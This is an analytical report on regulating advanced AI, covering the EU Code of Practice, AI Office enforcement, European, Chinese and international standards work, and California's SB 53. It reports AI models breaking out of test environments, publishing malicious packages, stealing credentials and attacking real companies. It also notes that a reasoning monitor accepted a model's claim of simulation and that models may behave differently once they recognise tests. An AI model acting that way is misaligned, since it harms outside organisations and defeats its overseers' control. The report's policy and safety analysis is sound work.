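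After release, the provider must give some independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. It must also protect the model against theft by outsiders. The glossary describes the expected attackers as a group comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

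The provider should give the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these providers, a report on the model and its risks by the time the model is released. A provider acting in good faith may send a shorter interim report by then and the full one up to 15 business days later. The report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the conditions under which that justification would fail. This justification is close to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm, although the chapter doesn't use the term.

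The Code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents match those in draft EN 18286, except that the Code adds a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including a model copying its own weights out of secure storage.

CSET calls the chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure such models. But the chapter sets no limit that every model must meet. Each provider sets its own risk tiers and decides what is acceptable, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach opposite decisions. The AI Office receives both companies' unredacted frameworks and can challenge either decision, but the Code contains no figure it could cite in doing so.

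The chapter also applies only to models, not to the systems people build with them. A company that only builds an agent on someone else's model has no duties under it, but the model's provider must consider how others are likely to use the model, including in agents.

### Commitment 8: who answers for the risk

Commitment 8 is mostly about the four responsibilities that providers must assign under Measure 8.1. If a developer discovers that its new model is very good at finding flaws in hospital software, an executive who runs research or product development is responsible for managing that risk. A second executive, perhaps a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the work. A board committee oversees the process, and an internal auditor or someone similar tells the board whether the arrangements are adequate.

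The Code presumes that a provider with this structure fulfils Measure 8.1. That presumption applies only within the Code, so it gives less protection than the presumption of conformity that comes with a harmonised standard. Smaller companies may use a simpler structure.

The strictest condition bars the second executive from also running research or product development. A company would lose the presumption if its head of research monitored the risks of that research, and the AI Office could see this from the company's framework. The company could still argue that another arrangement suits it.

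The rest of the commitment is looser. Measure 8.2 requires the people responsible to have appropriate staff, money, information and computing power, but gives no amounts. Measure 8.3 requires a "healthy risk culture". Suggested signs of one include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against people who report risks to the authorities. These are only examples, so a provider could lack several of them and still comply.

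Commitment 8 doesn't specify who can stop a release. Elsewhere, the Code forbids a provider from going ahead while the provider considers the risk unacceptable, and it requires the report to the AI Office to explain how the provider made the decision, but the head of research could still be the one who decides.

In October 2026 the European Commission published a report on how to interpret Commitment 8. It focuses on Measure 8.1, which it describes as most in need of clarification, and uses legal analysis and practice in other safety-critical industries to build a checklist for providers. Guidance on who should hold which job took more than a year, so guidance on the acceptable-risk clauses will probably take much longer.

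### What the AI Office can enforce

The duties behind the Code have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate or punish anyone for the first year (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to use the AI Office to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*). The percentage is higher for companies with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion.

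These powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office has also opened a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on general-purpose models (EUbusiness, 2026, *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements*).

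The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. He reads the requests as a sign that the office now expects companies to have their documents ready.

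In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, according to Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026). His complaint suggests that the reporting system wasn't working as its drafters had hoped, though OpenAI may still have met the Code's five-day deadline for reporting the incident, since reports go to the AI Office and not to Parliament.

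According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor. The newsletter also describes an open letter in which three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU needs the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results.

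That capacity is small. In July 2026 the evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Code's drafters had called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, with higher pay and faster hiring, as at the UK's AI Security Institute. A team of 36 can read the reports of 15 providers closely, but it will struggle to repeat many of their tests.

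### No European standard for these models yet

The Commission hasn't requested a harmonised standard for general-purpose models. All ten subjects of its request to JTC 21, the European AI committee, concern high-risk systems.

The law allows for such a standard. Under *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, a general-purpose model that follows a cited standard would be presumed to conform with the duties the standard covers. The Act requires the Commission to request standards for high-risk systems without undue delay, but requires requests on general-purpose models only "as applicable", so the Commission can wait to make them.

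The Commission wanted to test the Code in practice before moving ahead with standards for AI models, according to *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The article reported that companies might be left without legal certainty until at least 2030. There is a good case for waiting, because a committee that began in 2025 would have standardised methods that were already changing. But waiting disadvantages providers that want to know where they stand. Following the Code isn't conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the Code's objectives as set out in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial guide by one of the vice-chairs.

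The Code would lose some of its role once a harmonised standard was published, because the Act lets providers rely on a code only until then. The standard might also be weaker than the Code. The Code defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, whereas the Commission's request to JTC 21 defines it as accepted good practice. If the Commission reused that definition, a provider could do less than the Code requires and get more legal protection than the Code offers.

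The Code could also influence international standards. The drafters called their chapter a possible starting point for global standards, and one of its recitals says that signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects. A standards committee could adopt the Code's incident-reporting deadlines or its definition of a rigorous test almost unchanged.

### China's frontier framework and the road to WG9

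In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. The framework uses two kinds of threshold. A yellow line is an early warning, and a developer whose model crosses it should strengthen safeguards and control who gets access. A red line marks an intolerable risk, and crossing it means suspending development or deployment.

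The laboratory applied the framework to recent models in a report on seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research by AI, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between models. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and some reasoning models crossed it for self-replication or deception. The researchers couldn't rule out that most models had also crossed the yellow line for biological and chemical risks. These results are well over a year old and are of little use for judging today's models, but the report showed that a Chinese laboratory could test for dangers that no Chinese standard yet covers.

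Like the Code, the framework bases its thresholds on capabilities and includes a duty to stop at some point. It proposes the same thresholds for every developer, whereas the Code has each provider set its own. The framework is voluntary, however, and one of its two authors builds models.

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, is a network of existing institutions that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it mainly represented China in international discussions and also advised the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not appear set up to test models itself. Several of its members do run tests, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry.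 Some have tested whether a model could help a user make dangerous chemicals, although the paper notes that the quality of the tests is sometimes unclear.

Zhou Bowen is the most direct link to formal standards. He leads the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which co-wrote the framework and belongs to the Association, and he chairs WG9, the AI safety group of China's cybersecurity committee. He could therefore propose the framework's thresholds to the people who draft national standards.

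There is little sign that he has done so. None of the WG9 projects discussed in Zhuhai in spring 2026 was a standard on red lines, self-replication or dangerous biology. The draft on grading AI applications considers capability and autonomy, but that idea was already in version 2.0 of the cybersecurity committee's own risk framework. So far the link is through people and institutions, with no visible borrowing of text. A possible reason, according to Singer and colleagues, is that the government's immediate priority was economic growth, and it probably supported the Association mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions.

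### American guidance and California's law

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre is part of NIST, the federal institute for measurement and technical standards. It works with developers on voluntary tests of models for national security risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and represents American interests in international standards work.

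Before its name changed, the institute published two drafts of guidance on managing the misuse of powerful models. The second, from January 2025, has much in common with the EU's chapter. Under this draft, a developer should anticipate how people might misuse a model, measure that risk, protect the model against theft and deal with the risk before release.

The centre's future looked uncertain in mid-2025, but it was still operating in early 2026. That January it published draft guidance on running automated benchmark tests of language models, and in February it started a standards initiative to make AI agents secure and able to work together. The centre can't require developers to follow any of this.

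California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is binding on developers. It took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Developers of such models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The penalty for a breach is up to $1 million, which is small for a company of that size.

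The framework must first describe how the developer incorporates national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The law doesn't name any standard or require a developer to adopt one, so a developer could describe an approach that uses very few standards, especially while few exist. Because the clause lists industry practices alongside formal standards, developers can meet it with documents they wrote together.

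Still, the clause could let a future standard take effect without a new law. If ISO and IEC published a good standard for red teaming, a large developer would have to explain publicly how it takes such standards into account. If the developer then promised in its framework to follow the standard, the state could penalise it for breaking that promise.

A developer can largely satisfy both the EU's Code and California's SB 53 with one document. METR, a group that evaluates models, wrote *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) for an imaginary developer. The sample draws primarily on the Code, but also on SB 53 and existing company policies. Companies that copy such a sample could create a common format well before any committee agrees on one.

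### What the committees have under way

WG9, JTC 21 and ISO/IEC SC 42, the international AI subcommittee, have a few projects related to dangerous-capability tests, loss of control or safety cases. The table lists the closest ones.

| Committee | Project | Connection to advanced AI | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| WG9 | Agent applications (mandatory) | Human intervention and emergency shutdown | In drafting, due around December 2027 |
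| WG9 | Grading of AI applications | Capability and autonomy affect the risk level | Draft published in July 2026 |
| JTC 21 | prEN 18229-3, human oversight | Control of high-risk systems | Unfinished in July 2026 |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | ISO/IEC TS 25568, generative AI risks | Weapons and uncontrolled autonomy in the original outline | Committee draft stage from May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | ISO/IEC 42119-7, red teaming | A method that could reveal dangerous capabilities | In drafting in June 2026 |
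| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Human oversight | Control of AI systems in general | In development in June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | Incident reports | Could record failures of advanced AI | In drafting in June 2026 |
| ISO/IEC SC 42 | ISO/IEC TS 8200, controllability | Handing control from a system to a person | Published in 2024 |

None of these is a test of whether a model can help make a weapon or carry out a cyberattack. The red teaming project comes closest, but it covers a method, and somebody else would have to decide which capabilities to look for and what level of them is unacceptable. Loss of control is covered better, mostly through older ideas about human oversight and emergency stops, but these help much less with a model that hides what it is doing than with an agent that makes a mistake.

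No known project in the three programmes is about safety cases. WG9 discussed 16 proposals in May 2026, more than it discussed in Zhuhai, so the list may be missing a newer project.

### Speed, openness, authorship and legal effect

| Text | Time to write | Authors | Openness | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, safety chapter | Eleven months | Nine named experts | Public drafts, free final text | Voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties |
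| Chinese frontier framework | Unknown | A laboratory and a safety organisation | Free final text | None |
| US centre's guidance | Varies | Federal staff | Public drafts, free texts | None |
| Frameworks under SB 53 | Up to each developer | The developer | Public, with some redactions | Developer must follow its own text |
| EN 18286 | Nearly three and a half years from first request to citation | JTC 21's experts, with no public list | Public enquiry, final text on sale | Presumption of conformity |
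| WG9's agent standard | 18 months planned from approval | State bodies and a state-owned company | Text not yet final | Will bind every provider in China |

The Code took about a quarter as long to produce as EN 18286, partly because nine people could settle disagreements without a ballot. It still came out ten weeks after the AI Act's deadline. Speed will matter again when the text needs revising. The drafters suggested a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases, while a European standard would have to go back through its committee and another enquiry.

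The Code is more open than a European standard in one respect. Anyone can read its safety chapter for free and look up who wrote it, whereas outsiders had to search LinkedIn to estimate who sits on JTC 21. But the Commission appointed the Code's drafters, and people who disagreed with them had no vote and no formal appeal, while national standards bodies have both for European standards.

The weak point of the American and Chinese texts is who writes the rules. SB 53 lets developers write their own, and a model developer co-wrote the Chinese framework. People independent of the companies wrote the Code, but it too lets each provider choose its risk tiers.

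EN 18286 has a higher formal status than the Code, but the Code has legal effect sooner. The duties that EN 18286 supports don't apply until December 2027. The AI Office can already fine providers of advanced models for breaching the Act, and it can use the Code to judge whether those that signed it have complied.

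## Whether standards committees can write meaningful requirements for advanced AI

No committee has yet published a standard that a developer could fail because its model can escape human control or help someone build a weapon. Sceptics expect this to continue. They argue that nobody can measure the properties that matter, that committees move more slowly than the technology, and that the need for consensus weakens texts. They also argue that the experts needed don't take part, that private bodies end up making value judgements, and that nobody competent checks compliance.

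Of these reasons, the one about measurement is the most serious, because if it were entirely true, it would rule out performance requirements by itself. The others only explain why a requirement might be late, weak or unenforced, and governments can do something about each of those problems. The measurement reason also weakens the one about slow committees, because delay does little harm if nobody can measure anything useful yet.

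When ISO/IEC SC 42 was a year old, Cihon (2019) argued in *Standards for AI Governance* that international standards could build trust between countries and between competing laboratories, keep developers' attention on safety, and let them share information about threats without setting off a race.

### Whether anyone can measure what matters

*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains why it is hard to write AI tests that independent laboratories can repeat. The same model can answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Small changes in the test data can cause large drops in performance. Developers also update models often, so within months a test result may describe a version that is no longer sold.

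One proposed solution is to stop requiring identical outputs and require stable measurements instead. A laboratory would fix the software version and random settings for a baseline, vary the conditions in a controlled way, and report how much the result changes.

Some dangerous behaviour already seems stable enough for committees to write requirements about it. In 2026 several of Anthropic's Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests, and the company then built a simulation of the worst case. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of the simulated runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 percent.

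Suppose a second laboratory ran Mythos 5 and one of the newer models 50 times each. The standard error of a share *p* measured over *n* runs is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is about 6 percentage points for each model and about 9 for the difference between them. The 50-point gap is more than five times the standard error of the difference, so the second laboratory would almost certainly rank the two models in the same order.

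It is much harder to show that such a test predicts what a model will do outside the laboratory. The newer models did harm only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the result to the real world. Nothing in the company's own pre-release tests had suggested misbehaviour this serious. Sceptics are therefore right to doubt that these tests predict behaviour, though mostly wrong to doubt that they are repeatable. If a committee set a limit of 5 percent on this simulation, a developer might meet it with a model that had only become better at recognising tests.

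Some useful requirements avoid the problem because they concern the safeguards around a model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes that monitoring standards specify how quickly a monitor must detect an attack, how often it may raise a false alarm and how much activity it must cover. For protecting a model's weights, it recommends requiring specific controls with measurable properties rather than "adequate" protection. An assessor can check most of this without a theory of how the model works internally.

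### Forty-one months

The European Commission sent its first request for AI standards on 22 May 2023 and cited EN 18286 almost 41 months later, on 14 October 2026.

When the request went out, Anthropic had released only one generation of Claude, two months earlier. By the time of the citation it was on its fifth, so a new generation had arrived about every ten months. The product had also changed, from a model that mostly answered prompts one at a time to the models in the 2026 incidents, which worked by themselves for between 10 and 34 hours.

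| Text | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 (EU) | First request, 22 May 2023 | Cited, 14 October 2026 | Almost 41 months |
| First standard for the Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Request, February 2025 | Published, 18 November 2026 | About 21 months, without citation |
| GB 45438 on content labels (China) | Risk framework 1.0, September 2024 | In force, September 2025 | About 12 months |
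| Mandatory agent standard (China) | Approval, 27 June 2026 | Due around December 2027 | 18 months planned |
| Agent deployment guidelines (China) | Draft, 31 March 2026 | Issued, 1 July 2026 | 3 months |

The comparison is slightly unfair to Europe, because JTC 21 started before legislators had finished the AI Act, and only 27 months passed between the Act's publication and the citation. It also makes China look slightly faster than it was. TC260 had issued a practice guide on labels in August 2023, so moving from guidance to a binding rule took two years. A label is also far easier to specify than a quality management system. Still, the labels support Sheehan and Singer's expectation that China would turn guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States.

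AI's novelty explains only some of Europe's delay. Smith, who chairs an industry consortium on AI quality, points out that the revision of the European cement standard has been going on for over a decade, and that standards for medical devices, radio equipment and machinery were also late. The first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, came out faster, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. But cybersecurity committees had decades of earlier texts to draw on.

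How much slow drafting matters depends on what the standard contains. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes a choice between revising specific requirements as fast as the technology changes and writing about "best practices", which gives auditors little to go on. EN 18286 took the second approach. Its duty to assign responsibilities, for example, applies equally well to a chatbot from 2023 and an agent from 2026. The standard wasn't obsolete when it appeared because it contained few details that could go out of date.

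A limit on what an AI agent may do would become outdated quickly. Fort (2024) notes in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* that ISO and IEC usually revise a standard every five years, although a committee can start sooner. At the recent pace, Anthropic would release six generations of Claude in five years.

### Consensus and expertise

The Joint Research Centre reported in 2024 that JTC 21's members struggled to agree even on which new projects to start and what they should cover. The committee's size makes agreement harder. Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, calls it the largest and most inclusive that anyone in the standards community has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries. Including more interests makes the text more legitimate, but it also means more people may object to a draft.

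Whether the need for consensus weakens a text depends on what happens if the committee fails to agree. A company gains from blocking a strict clause only if the alternative is no clause. If the regulator would otherwise impose a stricter rule, the company may prefer a committee text that it can influence. Hennessy and Mügge describe this threat of public intervention as a constant background to private rule-making. They also list milder tools, such as funding, setting the agenda and publicly endorsing a standards body's work.

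The threat is weak in Europe for now, because the Commission has said it isn't planning common specifications. Hennessy and Mügge also warn that using the stronger tools could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation. The Chinese regulator has fewer such worries, and its backing is probably one reason that numerical limits stayed in the standard for generative AI services.

Not all companies want weak rules. A developer that already spends heavily on protecting its model weights has a commercial reason to support rules that make its rivals do the same.

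JTC 21 has hundreds of members, but standards committees are short of experts who have watched a dangerous model fail. Developers have that experience, and some of it is now public. Anthropic has published the transcript of its worst incident, so a drafter in Dublin or Beijing can read what the model did and write a clause against it. Drafters still depend on companies choosing to publish, and companies have less reason to do so when a transcript is more embarrassing.

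### Value judgements in private hands

In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) raised a constitutional objection in the month after JTC 21 was founded. Even a "technical" safety standard contains a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, and private bodies make that judgement in procedures where underfunded consumer groups struggle to take part. They argued that the AI Act, by adding fundamental rights to such standards, increased the danger that a court would find that the Commission had unlawfully transferred its rule-making power.

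The Commission can answer that it reviews every standard before citing it, and that governments and the European Parliament can object afterwards. This is a reasonable defence of a text that makes few hard choices. But when a committee avoids a value judgement, someone else has to make it. EN 18286 lets each provider set the limits, which leaves the judgement to an even more private body than the sceptics feared.

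Suppose a standards committee has a good test of whether an advanced AI model helps an amateur make a pathogen. Biologists and security testers can estimate whether releasing the model adds a one in ten thousand or a one in a million chance of disaster, but they have no special authority to decide which of these risks the public should accept.

*Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that companies, researchers and civil society should all take part directly in writing the standards, to make them both legitimate and adequate. That would help, but it would slow the work further. It seems better for the committee to write the test and a public authority to set the limit. The authority can then answer for that limit in parliament and in court, while the committee debates methods, which its members understand.

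### Whether anyone competent checks

The EU has few AI supervisors, but they have started questioning companies. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that 38 people were joining the AI Office to monitor AI companies. Officials may now also question company staff, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026). By September the Commission had sent questionnaires to dozens of companies, mostly about safety and copyright (The Star, *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers*, 2026). A questionnaire mainly shows what a company is willing to write down, so it is a poor substitute for running the models.

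The Claude incidents offer some evidence that outside review helps. Anthropic first searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while collecting transcripts for a review by the evaluation group METR, the company discovered a set that its search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Preparing for the review therefore improved the evidence before METR had reported anything.

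METR has access under an agreement that Anthropic chose to sign, initially for eight weeks. A standard could require companies to grant such access and specify what an assessor must see. It couldn't supply the assessors, though, and someone would still have to train and pay them. Li Yangchun's plan for China, in which third parties verify companies' own assessments, also depends on assessors who are not yet available.

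### What other safety fields had

IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, shows that a committee can set very strict numerical limits. It sorts protective functions into four levels. A function that works continuously must fail dangerously less than once in 100,000 hours at the lowest level and less than once in 100 million hours at the highest. The second figure is more than 11,000 years, too long to test a single device, so engineers calculate the rate from records of how often valves, relays and sensors fail, which industry has used in enormous numbers.

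This method doesn't fit software, because a relay wears out at random, but a program fails whenever it meets the conditions that trigger a fault, and every copy has the same fault. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes software development techniques, which become more demanding at each higher level, instead of requiring proof of a failure rate by testing. So even this standard relies on process requirements for the part that most resembles an AI model. At every level except the lowest, its table of software techniques also advises against using AI to correct faults.

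IEC 61508 offers limited support to people who defend process requirements for AI, because it prescribes techniques that programmers had used and studied for decades, such as reviewing code line by line. A trained model has billions of numbers in place of most of that code, and nobody can review them in the same way. IEC also took more than a decade to produce the standard. It began looking at the subject in the mid-1980s and published the standard between 1998 and 2000.

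Britain's offshore oil industry got demanding safety rules through Parliament and a regulator. In July 1988 explosions destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea and killed 167 people. A public inquiry under Lord Cullen found that the government's inspection of the platform the month before had been superficial. Under regulations from 1992, each operator had to submit a safety case, and an installation couldn't keep operating unless the safety regulator accepted it. Operators drew much of the evidence they cited from technical standards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, mentions these regulations and the car industry's ISO 26262 as the kind of support that AI safety cases still lack.

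Both fields had records of failures, parts that stayed the same for years, and operators who knew that an accident could ruin them. The offshore industry also had a disaster that nobody could dispute. Advanced AI has no comparable public record of failures, and each new model is in effect a new part. AI systems also face attackers who search for weaknesses, a threat that mechanical failures such as valve corrosion don't involve.

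Liability for AI is growing but still has gaps. Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, a person can claim compensation for damage from defective software without proving that the developer was careless. Only individuals can claim, so a company whose systems an AI agent breaks into must rely on other law. Insurers might add some pressure. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that they have a reason to want requirements that are thorough without being too burdensome for their clients. This seems less promising for the largest catastrophes, which no insurer could pay for.

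AI developers have an advantage over older industries because they can rerun an accident. When Lord Cullen investigated the Piper Alpha disaster, he had to rely largely on survivors' testimony because most of the platform was on the seabed. Anthropic could restart its model from chosen points in the transcript, change the evidence and see whether it still attacked. It could also search roughly 481 million transcripts for similar cases. If developers had to share such material, the AI industry could build up failure records much faster than relay makers did.

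### The Claude incidents under the rules

All four incidents happened during exercises in which a model has to break into a target machine and find hidden text. In its first report, Anthropic named Irregular as the partner company whose test environment was involved. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Its instructions did not list which systems it was allowed to attack.

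Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts and stopped after identifying them as real. A fourth case involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

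| Text | Whom it binds | What it would have required |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Anthropic, as a signatory | Risk assessment, outside evaluation and incident reports |
| EN 18286 | Providers of high-risk systems that choose to follow it | Nothing here, since these were not high-risk systems |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that adopt it | Management of suppliers, such as a testing partner |
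| ISO/IEC 42119-7, red teaming (in drafting) | Testers who adopt it | Possibly a check that the test environment is sealed |
| Chinese agent standard (in drafting) | Companies that offer agents in China | Limits on permissions and tools, logs and an emergency stop, but probably not in internal tests |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | Mainly that Anthropic follow its own published framework |

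The Code comes closest but still has gaps. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research before release, so the internal research model may have been outside the rules. The reporting deadlines start only when the provider learns of an incident, and Anthropic learned of the January case in August. This rule gives companies that search their records carelessly more time to report.

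Reporting worked in one respect. According to Euronext, an EU official said both Anthropic and OpenAI, which had a similar incident in July, told the Commission before telling the public. By then the models had already entered other people's systems.

The most useful clause would have been a routine one requiring someone who didn't build the test environment to try to reach an outside address from inside it before a dangerous test starts, and blocking the test if they succeed. A developer could fail that requirement, and an outsider could check it in minutes. Anthropic itself believes the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. No existing standard in the table contains such a clause, although the red teaming project could easily include one.

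The absence fits Cihon's prediction that market forces would be too weak to make companies adopt standards for research and other work far from a sale. Customers ask whether a product is secure but rarely ask what happened in a test before its release.

A sealed environment wouldn't cover every case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given it internet access. For such tests, a standard could require testers to list the permitted targets in writing and block access to everything else.

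It could also set a performance requirement for monitors and test them against recorded incidents. Anthropic has in effect tried this. The classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three main incidents, and the classifiers in its coding tool would have blocked two. A newer monitor that reads the model's reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated. All of these systems would have met a standard that required only "monitoring".

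### Remedies

The EU has already tried putting a code first and a standard later. The later standard could turn out weaker than the Code. The Commission could prevent this fairly simply by stating in its request that the standard may not require less than the Code.

Short-lived specifications would suit test methods. ISO and IEC already have the document types, and a committee could set a red teaming method to expire after, say, 18 months unless members renew or replace it. A method that lapsed without a successor would leave a gap, and companies might hesitate to build equipment for a test that could soon expire. In Europe such a document gives no presumption of conformity, though the interim documents in the Commission's October proposal might give companies some reason to use it.

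Committees could put limits in an annex to make them easier to update. Bisconti and Galisai suggest something similar, with general standards for methods and separate profiles that set thresholds for each sector. In Europe, however, the Commission assesses and cites a particular edition of a standard, so a new number in an annex would mean another round of approval. Keeping the number out of the standard would be quicker. The AI Act does this for computing power, where the Commission can change the threshold by its own legal act. The same arrangement would also give the value judgement to a public authority.

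Paying for safety researchers to sit on standards committees would cost little relative to the size of the problem. At €150,000 a year each, five full-time specialists would cost €750,000, a little over half of what the EU gives the consumer organisation ANEC on average. If at most five people write JTC 21's drafts, as one insider claimed, this would at least double the number. The salary is well below what a leading developer pays, so some of the best candidates would still say no. Paid experts also wouldn't have a vote, and a national body could reject a clause they had spent a year writing. The money should therefore pay for drafting and testing, because researchers gain influence at meetings only if they have a text to defend.

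Government safety institutes could bring both skill and authority to standard-setting. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) predicts that their expertise and funding will make the process better and faster. Fort compares three groups the institutes might work in. The first is the countries that signed the 2024 Seoul Declaration on AI safety, including the United States, Britain and Japan. She rates this group high on expertise and speed of response but low on legitimacy, and thinks it could agree on safety thresholds. A group that includes both the United States and China would, in her view, be slower but more legitimate, and might agree on plans for responding to incidents. She rates the full membership of ISO/IEC SC 42 high on legitimacy but low on expertise and speed, and thinks this suits it to work on interfaces and shared methods.

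These ratings are judgements from 2024, and the American institute, for one, has since changed its name and focus. Fort's division of labour still makes sense for methods, since a few institutes could develop a test and hand it to ISO/IEC SC 42 for wider use. It works less well for thresholds, because a limit that China did not help set is unlikely to bind Chinese developers at home. Institutes that run their own tests would also have to follow whatever rules they wrote. The British institute should have firm views on what a rule for test environments needs to contain after its experience with Mythos 5.
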